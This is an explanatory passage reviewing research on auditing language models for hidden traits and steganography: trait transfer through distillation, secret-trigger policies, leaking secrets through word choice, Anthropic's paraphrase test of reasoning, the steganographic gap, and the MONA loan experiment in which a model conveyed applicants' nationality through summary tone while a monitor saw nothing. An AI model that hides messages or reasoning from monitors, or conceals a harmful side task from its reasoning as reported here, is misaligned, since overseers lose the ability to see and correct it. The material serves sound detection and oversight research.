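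Such a word is easy to find afterwards. Madl compared the student's word probabilities with those of up to 30 clean students, trained comparably but without the trait, and flagged the token whose probability had risen most unusually. The AUROC was 0.999 for Pythia and 0.996 for Qwen3.5. In a test of 32 students from each family, the favoured word was always among the top five candidates. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the actual false-alarm rate on Pythia was 6.7%.

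The same scan was much less useful for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's factual claims whether or not they are true. Madl trained a student on a sycophantic teacher's probabilities but left out words of agreement and correction. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, and 59% when Madl also removed the neighbours of those words. The scan did raise an alarm, but an auditor could not tell from it what was unusual about the student, because no single word amounts to sycophancy. Suppressing the words it flagged left the behaviour unchanged.

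A policy with a secret trigger was even harder to detect. The student refused restricted requests unless the trigger was present, but the scan showed only that words of compliance had become more common. The student never displayed this policy on the neutral prompts available to the auditor. In both experiments the training prompts contained the claims or the restricted requests, so these behaviours, unlike the owl preference, weren't transmitted through wholly unrelated data.

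Madl also tried to predict transfer before any training, using the unaltered model and the teacher's weights. The test measures the angle between the student's first step d and the teacher's change Δ. It predicted transfer almost perfectly for the digit network (AUROC 0.997), but did no better than chance for favoured words in Qwen (AUROC 0.49). In Qwen, at a threshold with a 20% false alarm rate, it missed 70% of the transfers. An auditor who had calibrated the test on the digit network would have judged most of the affected models safe.

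### Finding a trait without naming it

Madl's scan doesn't require the auditor to guess the trait, as long as the trait is a word. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to find other traits without a guess. The auditor has the suspect teacher generate data for several tasks and trains a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset. The auditor then subtracts the base model's weights from those of each trained copy, which leaves one set of weight changes per task.

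The method relies on the trait changing the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed for the tasks vary. The auditor computes the average change m and a matrix S that describes how the changes vary around it. Her estimate of the trait's direction is

u ∝ S⁻¹m

which favours directions that are consistent across tasks. Suppose the trait contributes 1 unit on average with a variance of 0.01, and some skill contributes 10 units with a variance of 25. The average change is then mostly skill. If the two vary independently, applying S⁻¹ divides each by its variance, which gives 100 for the trait and 0.4 for the skill.

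Egan and colleagues prove that the estimated direction is close to the trait's if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and its strength isn't correlated with theirs. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with animal preferences and seven new tasks. When they greatly amplified the direction in a student, the student mentioned the animal in answers on unrelated subjects, so a person could identify the trait. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance. Consensus decoding, which can keep a trait out of the output when only a minority of datasets carry it, wouldn't help here because every dataset comes from the same teacher.

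The method always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. A teacher that consistently wrote shorter answers than the base model would presumably produce one too. Egan and colleagues therefore recommend the method for screening, with a person deciding what the direction means. They expect it to miss traits that transfer erratically or that are needed for the tasks, and consider such traits less worrying. Arithmetic doesn't require a preference for owls, but a tendency to flatter could be harder to separate from skill at answering letters politely.

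### All fine-tuning leaves a difference

A difference from the base model is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing, because fine-tuning is meant to change the model. Sun and colleagues could tell from a single response whether it came from the base or instruct version of the same model. Amram found that even two students trained in separate runs on the same teacher's output could be distinguished perfectly, because each gave its own answers a higher probability than the other student did.

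Compression can also change how strongly a hidden trait shows. Masud and Shefa compressed their panda students' weights to 4-bit precision using two standard methods. One raised the chance of answering "panda" to about 64%, and the other lowered it to about 29%, while the controls stayed near 17 or 18%. Students that had learned the preference from text openly about pandas hardly changed. Internally, more than 99% of the original fine-tuning survived both methods. An audit of the 16-bit model, or one that looked only at the weights, would therefore have misjudged both compressed versions.

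A model's divergence from its base model is a poor guide to whether it is leaking information. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) fine-tuned models to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt through their replies. For most of these models, the divergence stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning. Westphal et al. also calculate that, in a favourable case, a model could hide ten bits per token with a divergence of only 0.038 bits per token.

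The calculation assumes that the required token is always the second most likely one, which would rarely be true. It also depends on the model always writing its most likely token, since a slight change in probabilities can change which token that is. If the model sampled its tokens instead, a divergence of 0.038 bits would limit the leak to 0.038 bits per token on average. An auditor could compare the most likely tokens directly, but ordinary fine-tuning changes many of those as well.

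Westphal and colleagues examined the activations instead. They gave each model 1,000 prompts with different secrets and trained probes to predict the secret from the activations. Probes on the late layers were up to 33% more accurate in the leaking models than in the base model. When the auditor knew the code, the probes typically got 95 to 100% of the bits right at the final layer, compared with about 60% in the base model.

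Probes trained without knowledge of the code also did better on most of the leaking models. This held when a quarter of the training data was ordinary instruction data, and usually even when nobody could have decoded the secret from the text. The auditor needs access to the activations. She also needs a good idea of what might be leaking, because she has to supply secrets for the probes to learn from. Westphal and colleagues warn that future training methods may be able to evade such probes.

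These comparisons were with the base model, so some of the gain could come from fine-tuning that makes a model attend more closely to the line containing the secret. A model trained to copy reference numbers into its letters, with no hidden message, might show a similar gain. Madl's clean students are a better control here because they have also been trained and are subject to the same ordinary drift. But the auditor needs a teacher she knows is clean to produce them.

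### What vouches for the base model?

This comparison cancels out any habit the base model already had, just as the fruit test cancels out a constant preference for plums. The auditor would see only what the later training added, including everything the company wanted it to add.

A base model could acquire such a habit from its training data. Masud and Shefa note that language models increasingly train on text written by other models, and the number experiments show that removing visible signs of a trait from such text may not remove the trait. The need for a shared starting point offers some protection, since a base model trained from random weights has little in common with the models that wrote its data. But this protection is incomplete, because the favoured words in Madl's work passed between independently trained models.

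An outside auditor also has to trust the developer's statement that a published base model is the suspect's predecessor. Amram's results with Qwen and Olmo suggest that she can depend less on this statement by using base models from several unconnected companies. Amram also argues that a base model is less likely than a chat model to hide what it detects, because it is thought to have no settled character or intentions and the auditor uses only its probabilities. If unconnected base models all favour the same description, tampering by one company is unlikely to be the reason. The models could still share a mistake, because they learned from much of the same text.

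For traits like sycophancy, Madl concludes that inspecting the finished model is not enough and that developers need to control which teachers and data go into training. Records of those teachers and data could give an auditor independent grounds for trusting a base model. The records would have to start at the beginning of the base model's training, because records of fine-tuning alone would not cover the origin of the base model's own habits.

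## Anthropic's test of reasoning against its own paraphrase

Anwar and colleagues reproduce an odd passage from OpenAI's o3, taken from Schoen and colleagues (2025). In o3's reasoning, words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" repeatedly appear where their ordinary meanings make no sense. They could be a code or a harmless by-product of training.

Such a residue can build up through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes whatever it wrote in the successful attempts more likely, including useless words. If "overshadow" happened to appear in several successful attempts, the model may go on writing it for no reason. Biddulph (2025) calls such leftovers vestigial reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite Jose (2025), who used a language model to judge whether reasoning was legible and found unusual language in other leading models besides o3.

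A code and a residue would both look strange, so an auditor with no standard of normal reasoning can't tell them apart by counting odd words. But she may be able to find out whether the wording matters by paraphrasing it. If the model still reasons just as well, the original wording probably didn't contain much that the model needed.

### Training on paraphrases

Fabien Roger described a test of this kind in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The scratchpad is where a model writes its chain of thought. In Roger's example of a code, a model stores one bit by choosing a bulleted or a numbered list and uses that bit later in its reasoning, while a monitor would see only ordinary lists.

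Roger began with 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved a maths problem correctly. He told an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to paraphrase each one, standardising the style and using common formatting. He discarded both versions if the paraphrase was at least 25% longer or shorter than the original, which happened in about 10% of cases. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original scratchpads and another on the paraphrases. Finally, he compared the two copies' scores on problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, with each copy writing its own reasoning from beginning to end.

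The standard of comparison is a paraphrase of the same reasoning, so the test doesn't require reasoning known to be free of hidden messages. If the model had been storing bits it needed in its choice of list, the copy trained on paraphrases could not have learned to do the same and should solve fewer problems.

A more direct test would paraphrase each paragraph while the model is still thinking and make it continue from the new wording. As a first step, Roger asked the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, without any paraphrasing, and this alone lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing would therefore be weak evidence of a hidden code, since the disruption itself could cause it. Training a fresh copy of the model on the paraphrases lets it adapt to their style.

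### How much the wording could contribute

The two copies scored almost the same. Figures that Roger gave in replies to readers of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, and he put the statistical uncertainty of a single score at about 1 point. Removing the reasoning entirely lowered scores by more than 50 points.

A small gap doesn't prove that the code is small, because the paraphraser may have left most of it intact. Roger therefore estimated an upper limit:

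contribution of the code ≤ gap in scores / share of the code that paraphrasing destroys

Judging from the paraphrases, Roger thought they must have broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and content. The limit is then 1.4 / 0.2 = 7 points, a small part of the 50 or more that reasoning adds. With a gap of 5 points, the limit would be 25, half of the 50, and he said a gap that large in a future model would worry him a great deal.

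The one-fifth figure is a judgement, and the limit depends heavily on it. If paraphrasing had destroyed only a twentieth of the code, the limit would be 28 points. The formula also assumes that a code loses usefulness in proportion to the share destroyed, but a code with built-in repetition could lose a fifth of its marks and still work. Roger called the argument a rough sketch, partly because a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points.

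Roger also checked whether the scratchpad helped only because extra tokens allow more computation. A copy of the model trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, so the content of the reasoning matters. In another experiment, deleting 5% of the words at random lowered the score slightly and deleting 20% lowered it much more, for both original and paraphrased scratchpads. Roger considered this result ambiguous, because base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text even if it never contained a code.

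### Later Claude models

Anthropic has repeated the test on stronger models and published the results in system cards, its reports on new models' abilities and safety. Copies trained on the original reasoning and copies trained on paraphrases had very similar scores in both the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

| Model | Scratchpads | Paraphraser | Test questions |
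|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | AIME 2025, a maths competition |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own maths problems |

According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, the copies trained on originals and paraphrases scored between 86.4% and 86.6%, while one trained with empty scratchpads scored 16.3%. If paraphrasing again destroyed at least a fifth of any code, the code contributed at most about 1 of the 70 points reasoning added. The newer paraphraser may well have destroyed more than the first, because Anthropic had changed its instructions so that it copied large chunks of the original less often.

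Both tests used scratchpads from a version of the model earlier than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic expects the released version would give similar results, because a code would probably emerge gradually and most of the reinforcement learning was already done.

A model can also hide information without a code, by leaving it out of its reasoning. When Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, the model referred to the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic warns that although the model probably doesn't use a code, it may not always write down what a monitor would need to know.

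Anthropic's newer cards, the June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the September *System Card* (2026) for their 5.1 versions, list no section on encoded content in their tables of contents. Yet a paraphrase test would be especially interesting for Mythos 5, because Anthropic found its reasoning denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with rare passages that were "almost completely illegible".

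For Mythos 5, Anthropic instead used maths and physics questions that have only a few known solution methods. A judge model checked whether the reasoning mentioned one of these methods, and Mythos 5 did about as well as other recent Claude models. The known methods are a standard from outside the model, but the check would not detect extra information hidden alongside a normal solution.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Mythos 5 succeeded 64% of the time, Mythos Preview 78% and Opus 4.8 30%. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats a strong ability to do this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

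Illegible passages would also make a paraphrase test harder to interpret. If the meaning of "overshadow" in a sentence is unclear, a paraphraser has to copy the word or drop it. If it drops the word and the score stays the same, it becomes more plausible that the word is a residue. If the score falls, the word contributed to the score, but it could be a private shorthand that isn't meant to hide anything. OpenAI is best placed to run this test on o3, because the test requires the base model and a large supply of the original reasoning.

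### Equal scores with a code still present

Anwar and colleagues say Roger's test can detect even perfectly secure steganography, because it measures how much the text helps the model and needs no cover distribution. But they note that it can't detect codes that survive paraphrasing, which their own measure, the steganographic gap, is meant to detect. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) demonstrated such codes with four open models.

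A code can also survive paraphrasing by accident. If a paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one and every bulleted list into a numbered one, each list still carries its bit, and a base model could learn the reversed code as easily as the original. To destroy the bit, the paraphraser must always use the same kind of list or choose at random. Roger let it make random choices for this reason, but acknowledged that nobody knows how much of the link between wording and content remained.

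One reader objected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have learned the same code as its successor and preserved it when paraphrasing. Roger agreed that a paraphraser from the same family wasn't ideal, though he would be very surprised if it could recognise the code. Another reader described a model that has a bad reason for wanting to comply with a request and argues itself into complying for a respectable one, which a paraphrase would keep. Roger replied that he worried more about reasoning hidden in the meaning of a text than in its wording, but guessed that current models do little of either.

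The two scores would also match if the base model couldn't learn the code from the original scratchpads, because neither copy would then have it. An auditor can look for this by comparing the copy trained on the originals with the model that wrote them. If the copy does much worse, it may have failed to learn a code, or it may just need more training.

The test also can't detect messages meant for somebody else. Suppose the letter-writing company applied it to the model that chooses "but" or "however" according to whether an account is under investigation. Paraphrasing would scramble the two words, so the copy trained on paraphrases would stop leaking. But the leak never helped the model write letters, so the copy would write them equally well and the company would find no gap in performance.

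### Unequal scores without a code

Paraphrasing can lower a score by damaging reasoning that contains no hidden message. In one of Roger's examples, the original model correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" and checks its calculation. The paraphraser changes this to "This is wrong." The copy trained on paraphrases learned this habit and, on the same problem, rejected correct values for the sine and cosine.

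An unfamiliar style can also lower scores, since a base model is worse at imitating text unlike its training data. Roger tried to prevent this by asking for common formatting. Scores were somewhat lower when he had the scratchpads paraphrased in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent. Chunking may have destroyed more of a code, but the uneven style is a simpler explanation. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore rule out damage by the paraphraser before suspecting the model. Equal scores are easier to interpret in this respect, because damage to honest reasoning would tend to produce a gap.

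### How easily models learn hidden reasoning

If models rarely learn to hide their reasoning, the codes this test misses matter less. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares how readily models learn three skills. Steganographic messaging means hiding values the model has been given in an ordinary-looking answer. Encoded reasoning means working through a problem in an illegible format without trying to look normal. Steganographic reasoning means working through one problem inside text that seems to be about another.

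For example, a model might answer a user's question while keeping track of a hidden switch. The prompt gives a series of instructions to flip the switch or leave it alone, and the model must record the switch's position after each instruction through the formatting of successive words. In a harder task, the model tracks a ball under one of five cups through a series of moves that rearrange the cups. Schulz and colleagues turned off the model's usual chain of thought, so it could write its working only in the answer. A second model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious each answer looked.

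A model can work out a few moves internally and then write down the results, so recording the right positions isn't enough to show hidden reasoning. Schulz and colleagues therefore also checked whether the hidden working made the final answer more accurate than answering at once.

The researchers first gave eight leading models a description of a code and two worked examples. The models could accurately hide values they were given, but when they had to compute the values themselves, they typically got the first few right and then did no better than guessing. In the cup task, hiding intermediate steps didn't improve any model's final answer.

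Schulz and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the switch task, with a prompt that described the code. The table shows the share of positions the model encoded correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

| Skill | Positions encoded correctly |
|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | Nearly 100%, almost immediately |
| Steganographic messaging | Nearly 100% within about 100 training steps |
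| Steganographic reasoning in answers to maths questions | 69% after 760 steps |
| Steganographic reasoning in answers to a packing puzzle | 100% within about 20 steps |

When the model had to invent its own code, it again learned messaging and encoded reasoning quickly, but its steganographic reasoning levelled off just above chance. Direct training on correct examples worked better. Six models, with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters, needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn steganographic reasoning as messaging, and some never learned it on some tasks.

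The difficulty of learning from examples also applies to Roger's test, which relies on a base model learning any code from about 10,000 scratchpads. But Roger was looking for hidden steps that help with the same problem the text openly discusses, and these may be easier to learn than hidden reasoning about something unrelated.

Schulz and colleagues know of no production model that has reasoned steganographically, and their results on ordinary text suggest that such reasoning wouldn't arise easily. The exception is the packing puzzle, in which the model tries several combinations of items to find the best set that fits within a weight limit. The order of these attempts is arbitrary, so the model can record a bit by including or leaving out a particular item. GPT-5.5 learned to do this from the prompt alone. It tracked the switch through 24 instructions and gave the right final position 92%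 of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately.

A model can learn to use hidden steps without being rewarded for them. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final position of the switch, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at chance, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. It had started using the code from the prompt because this helped it get the answer right.

Roger's test would probably miss this code. A faithful paraphrase has to keep the items in each combination because they are part of the text's meaning, so it would keep the hidden bits too. Ordinary maths reasoning also leaves a model some arbitrary choices, such as which case to try first, though usually fewer than the packing puzzle does.

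## Comparing two readers of the same text

A faithful paraphrase preserves any code that lies in the meaning of a text. Anwar and colleagues instead give the same unchanged text to two readers and compare how much it helps each with a chosen task. The Receiver may have the code, while the Sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability, does not.

### Usable information

Shannon's information theory doesn't capture this difference because it doesn't account for how hard a text is to read. Encrypting a letter may remove none of its information in Shannon's sense, even though nobody can use that information without the key. In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed measuring information relative to a class of readers with limited abilities. On this measure, a letter in French contains no usable information for readers who know only English. Translating the letter creates usable information for them,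 although in Shannon's theory processing a text can never add information to it.

Xu and colleagues scored readers by the probabilities they gave to the right answer. Anwar and colleagues allow any score, such as the share of correct answers. The usable information in a text Z is then

I(Z) = U(with Z) − U(without Z)

where U is the best average score that a class of readers can reach on the task. Readers are free to ignore the text, so I(Z) is never negative. The steganographic gap is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's:

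Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing this by the Receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

When the normalised gap is positive, it is the share of the text's value to the Receiver that the Sentinel can't obtain. In the letter-writing example, the accomplice gains 50 percentage points and an innocent reader gains nothing, so the normalised gap is 1. Anwar and colleagues count a text as steganographic if the gap is positive.

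The normalised gap can be expressed in terms of the classical theory when the task is to tell message-bearing texts from innocent ones, with equal numbers of each. Anwar and colleagues assume that the Receiver always knows which is which, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The best possible Sentinel's accuracy rises by half the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of texts under the message-bearing and innocent distributions. The normalised gap is therefore 1 − TV. Under Cachin's perfect security, no statistical test can detect the scheme, so the TV is zero and the normalised gap is 1, its maximum. A scheme with a divergence of 0.1 bits has a normalised gap of at least 0.81.

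Nobody can search for the best possible reader in practice, so Anwar and colleagues prompt a model to answer immediately, with and without the text, and average the results over many texts and answers. If the prompts don't bring out the Sentinel's full ability, the measured gap will be too large and may cause a false alarm. If they don't bring out the Receiver's full ability, the auditor may miss a code.

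### Codewords for a coin

In one set of experiments, Anwar and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reason about coin puzzles. The model is told which side the coin starts on and whether each flip lands on the same side as the one before, and must name the final side. The first copy reasoned in ordinary words. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and lost reward if it used the ordinary words. The third had two codewords for each side, "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails.

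Each copy could then serve as Receiver or Sentinel. When the copy with four codewords read its own reasoning, its accuracy rose by 0.52, or 52 percentage points. The copy that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 0.37 from the same text. The gap is 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, and the normalised gap is

1 − 0.37 / 0.52 = 0.29

so about 29% of what the Receiver got from the text was out of the Sentinel's reach.

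| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Four | Two | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Two | None | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Two | Four | 0.50 | 0.48 | about 0.04 |
| None | None | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

For a Sentinel that lacks two codewords, the gap can be 0.29 or 0.70, depending on what other information it has. Anwar and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to measure a Sentinel's ability rather than infer it from the codebook. A reader that recognised only "Sun" and "Moon" in the last line, and guessed whenever it saw "East" or "West", would gain about 0.26 if all four words were equally common. The actual gain of 0.37 suggests that the Sentinel inferred some of the unknown words from context.

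### Scrambled words and the choice of question

Anwar and colleagues showed the Receiver a clear text and the Sentinel a partly scrambled copy so they could vary the strength of a code gradually. Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, and a program scrambled each word with a fixed probability using Rot13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet.

The clear reasoning raised the Receiver's accuracy from about 32% to 91%. A Sentinel running the same model reached 67% with half the words scrambled, which gives a normalised gap of 0.41. With 90% of the words scrambled, the Sentinel gained nothing from the reasoning, so the gap was 1. The researchers built the difference between the readers into the experiment, so these results show only that the measure responds to such a difference as expected.

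A smaller Sentinel, Qwen2.5-3B, solved only 15% of the problems by itself but 93% with the clear reasoning. This gain of 78 points exceeded the Receiver's 59, so the gap was negative. With a quarter of the words scrambled, the smaller Sentinel still gained slightly more than the Receiver (61 points to 58). An auditor using it would have found no code, though the gap with the larger Sentinel was 5 points at the same level of scrambling. A weak Sentinel can therefore lead an auditor to miss a code, as well as to infer one that isn't there.

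In these tests, the researchers first wrote all numbers as words, because Rot13 doesn't affect digits. When they left the digits in place, scrambling every word made almost no difference on school maths, because the sums were still legible. The scrambled reasoning raised the Receiver's accuracy by 58.4 points and the Sentinel's by 57.7.

A random half of these texts also contained an added sentence, such as one stating that the model was in evaluation mode. When asked whether the text mentioned evaluation, the Receiver gained 45 points and the Sentinel gained less than one. An auditor who asked only for the answer to the maths problem would have concluded that the scrambled text hid nothing.

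### A Sentinel from the same family

Anwar and colleagues next fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters with other pairs. The model had to solve a programming problem while adding a back door, a flaw that a secret input would activate. The readers had to find the secret input from the ciphered reasoning, and the researchers left out cases where the reasoning contained it in plain text.

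| Training examples | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1's gain (points) | Original GPT-4.1's gain | GPT-5's gain | Normalised gap, GPT-4.1 as Sentinel | Normalised gap, GPT-5 as Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 32.5 | −0.11 | 0.32 |
| 3,000 | 81.4 | 73.6 | 42.1 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 4,000 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 44.5 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 30.3 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 23.5 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

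The original GPT-4.1 read the cipher almost as well as the fine-tuned copy, and after 2,000 examples it did better. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family share tendencies that help one decode another's text. The cipher also left numbers unchanged, which may have helped every Sentinel because the secret inputs were largely numbers.

GPT-5 did much worse, although it is the stronger model. Anwar and colleagues found that it had often returned nothing, possibly because its safety training discourages it from handling coded text. Some of the gap is therefore due to GPT-5 not answering.

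The normalised gap of 1.00 in the last row is also less impressive than it looks. The fine-tuned model had become much worse at finding the secret, so the plain gap fell from 56 points at 5,000 examples to 23.5 at 6,000. A normalised gap of 1 means the Sentinel gained nothing, however little the Receiver gained, so an auditor should look at both figures.

### Helping the Sentinel

If the gap measures what a Sentinel fails to decode, it should shrink when the Sentinel gets help. Anwar and colleagues tested this by giving two Qwen models more time to think about coin puzzles written with "Sun" and "Moon". Whenever a model was about to stop, a program added the word "Wait", until the reasoning reached a set length. The gap shrank as the permitted length grew.

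A Sentinel with time to think might solve the puzzle itself and ignore the text. The instructions forbade this, and a judge model checked whether the Sentinel had worked out the codewords' meanings in its reasoning. The Sentinel did so more often when it could think for longer, which suggests it was decoding the text.

Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to close the gap on texts with four codewords. It earned reward for a small gap and lost reward if the Receiver's answers got worse, since it could otherwise have closed the gap by making the text useless to both readers. The Sentinel's gain rose from 0.035 to 0.48, while the Receiver's stayed at 0.51, so the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. In the sample transcripts, the paraphraser replaced the codewords with "Heads" and "Tails". A paraphraser trained only to preserve the Receiver's answers left the gap at 0.91.

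This could be a useful tool for making reasoning legible again, but to train it, the researchers needed puzzles with known answers and a Sentinel that they knew had never learned the code.

### The loan applications

The researchers chose all these codes themselves, but in *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) saw a code develop when they trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to decide on loans for fictional English and Welsh applicants. A program marked each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. It then reversed 30% of these decisions at random and made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. Nationality therefore always predicted the correct decision, while the finances predicted it 70% of the time.

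The model first read the application and wrote a summary of the relevant factors, then made its decision from the summary alone. Another copy of Gemini rated how far the summary discussed or hinted at nationality and deducted reward accordingly. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that used only the finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4, while the deductions for mentioning nationality stayed close to zero. To find out how, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. The model's reward fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality, and this information could only have reached the second step through the summary.

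The model encoded the message in the tone of its summaries. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her debts as very low relative to her income when she was Welsh, but when she was English it included a warning that she had very little disposable income and that this needed careful consideration. The model sometimes made an applicant with sound finances look worse by mentioning that the application contained no credit history.

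The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the secrecy. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, which then built on that habit.

Farquhar and colleagues' training method, MONA, prevented the code. It rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be, so the reward for the summary doesn't depend on the decision that follows. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its score.

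### From a public code to a private one

Farquhar and colleagues also asked whether anyone else could read the summaries. They gave them to an untrained copy of Gemini, had it make the decisions, and computed

advantage = (trained model's reward − untrained copy's reward) / trained model's reward

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the advantage was low at first because the model had found a tone that swayed any copy of Gemini in the right direction. The advantage later rose to about 50%. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the model had moved to a code that it could read better itself but that the untrained copy could read somewhat less well.

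But the model trained with MONA also had an advantage of about 50%, even though it used no code. It wrote neutral summaries and learned to make good decisions from the figures in them. If it earned the full 0.4, the untrained copy earned about 0.2, which corresponds to 60% correct decisions. So a large advantage can come from skill at the task. Changing the nationality distinguished the two models because it affected only the one that used the code.

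Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It didn't discover the code by itself, so for 1,000 training steps they rewarded it for writing positively about Welsh applicants and negatively about English ones without mentioning nationality. They then trained it for 2,000 steps, much as Farquhar and colleagues had done. It made the correct decision about 90% of the time, well above the 70% achievable from the finances alone.

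The trained model was the Receiver and the base model was the Sentinel. Both could see the application with the nationality removed, so a reader that was better at interpreting the figures would score higher even without the summary. When the task was to predict the decision, the summary raised the Sentinel's score by about 22 points and the Receiver's by 11, bringing both to 88%, so the normalised gap was −1. When the task was to name the nationality, the Receiver was right 44% of the time and the Sentinel 46%, and the summary helped neither.

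Anwar and colleagues say their results differ from the original experiment's because their model reached only the public stage. Further training was unstable, so they couldn't find out whether a private code would follow. The lack of a gap is unsurprising, because they had prepared the model by rewarding it for a tone that another model could recognise. Nobody has yet used the steganographic gap to follow a code from the public stage to the private one.

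### Is an openly readable code hidden?

Anwar and colleagues don't count the tone of the summaries as steganography, because any capable model can use it. Similarly, a letter in Simmons's prison wouldn't be a secret message if the warden understood its hints as well as the other prisoner did.

A bank's auditor would notice that a summary was discouraging, and might reject the applicant herself, without learning that the model had made it discouraging because the applicant was English. The summary conveys which decision to make but conceals why, so the policy still contains hidden intent. A test based on the gap between the two readers would not detect this, but changing the nationality in the applications would.

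The result for the nationality task is also weaker evidence than it seems. In this dataset, "Welsh" and "accept" always occur together. A reader who can predict the decision 88% of the time could name the nationality just as often if someone told it the rule. The information was in the summary, but neither model connected the decision to the nationality when asked. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can be better at writing a code than at reading it.

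### Six planted codes

In another version of the loan task, Anwar and colleagues taught a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, six codes for nationality. It learned from examples to write coded summaries and make decisions from them. The Sentinel was another copy of the model, trained to make the same decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries, so it had practised the task but never seen a code. On new ordinary summaries, it was right 68% of the time, close to the 70% limit.

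| What differs between English and Welsh applicants | Receiver's accuracy | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or small letters | 100% | 48% | 52 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100% | 66% | 34 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 73% | 28 |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 74% | 27 |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo with invented concerns | 100% | 52% | 48 |
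| Education and occupation praised or questioned | 100% | 72% | 28 |

All six codes produced a large gap. For the code that praised or questioned the applicant's education, the gap stayed at about 30 points after each of the two paraphrasers that Anwar and colleagues tried. Giving the Sentinel practice at the task also deals with the problem raised by the MONA model, whose advantage came from practice alone.

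The Sentinel could reach about 70% accuracy from the finances, so a perfect code should produce a gap of about 30 points. The 52-point gap for headings was too large to come from the code alone. The coded summaries were longer and more hesitant than the ones the Sentinel had trained on, which led it to accept nearly everyone. When the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, so about a third of the original gap had come from the unfamiliar style.

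Rewriting didn't help with the sceptical memos. Anwar and colleagues argue that the large gap was genuine, because the invented concerns misled the Sentinel while the Receiver ignored them. That is plausible, but the researchers could recognise both results as unusual only because they knew how much each code was worth. An auditor who found a 52-point gap in a real system wouldn't know that it should be 30.

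### The Sentinel as a reference

Anwar and colleagues present the gap as a way to detect hidden messages without a reference distribution, which avoids the circularity of having to collect innocent reasoning first. The auditor does not have to estimate how often innocent texts occur, but still needs to know how much an innocent reader would get from the text. The Sentinel's score provides that standard.

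Like the warden with the business letters, an auditor has to assume that her Sentinel lacks the code and that it is as good as the Receiver at using everything in the text that isn't coded. Anwar and colleagues state the second assumption formally and call it matched public capability.

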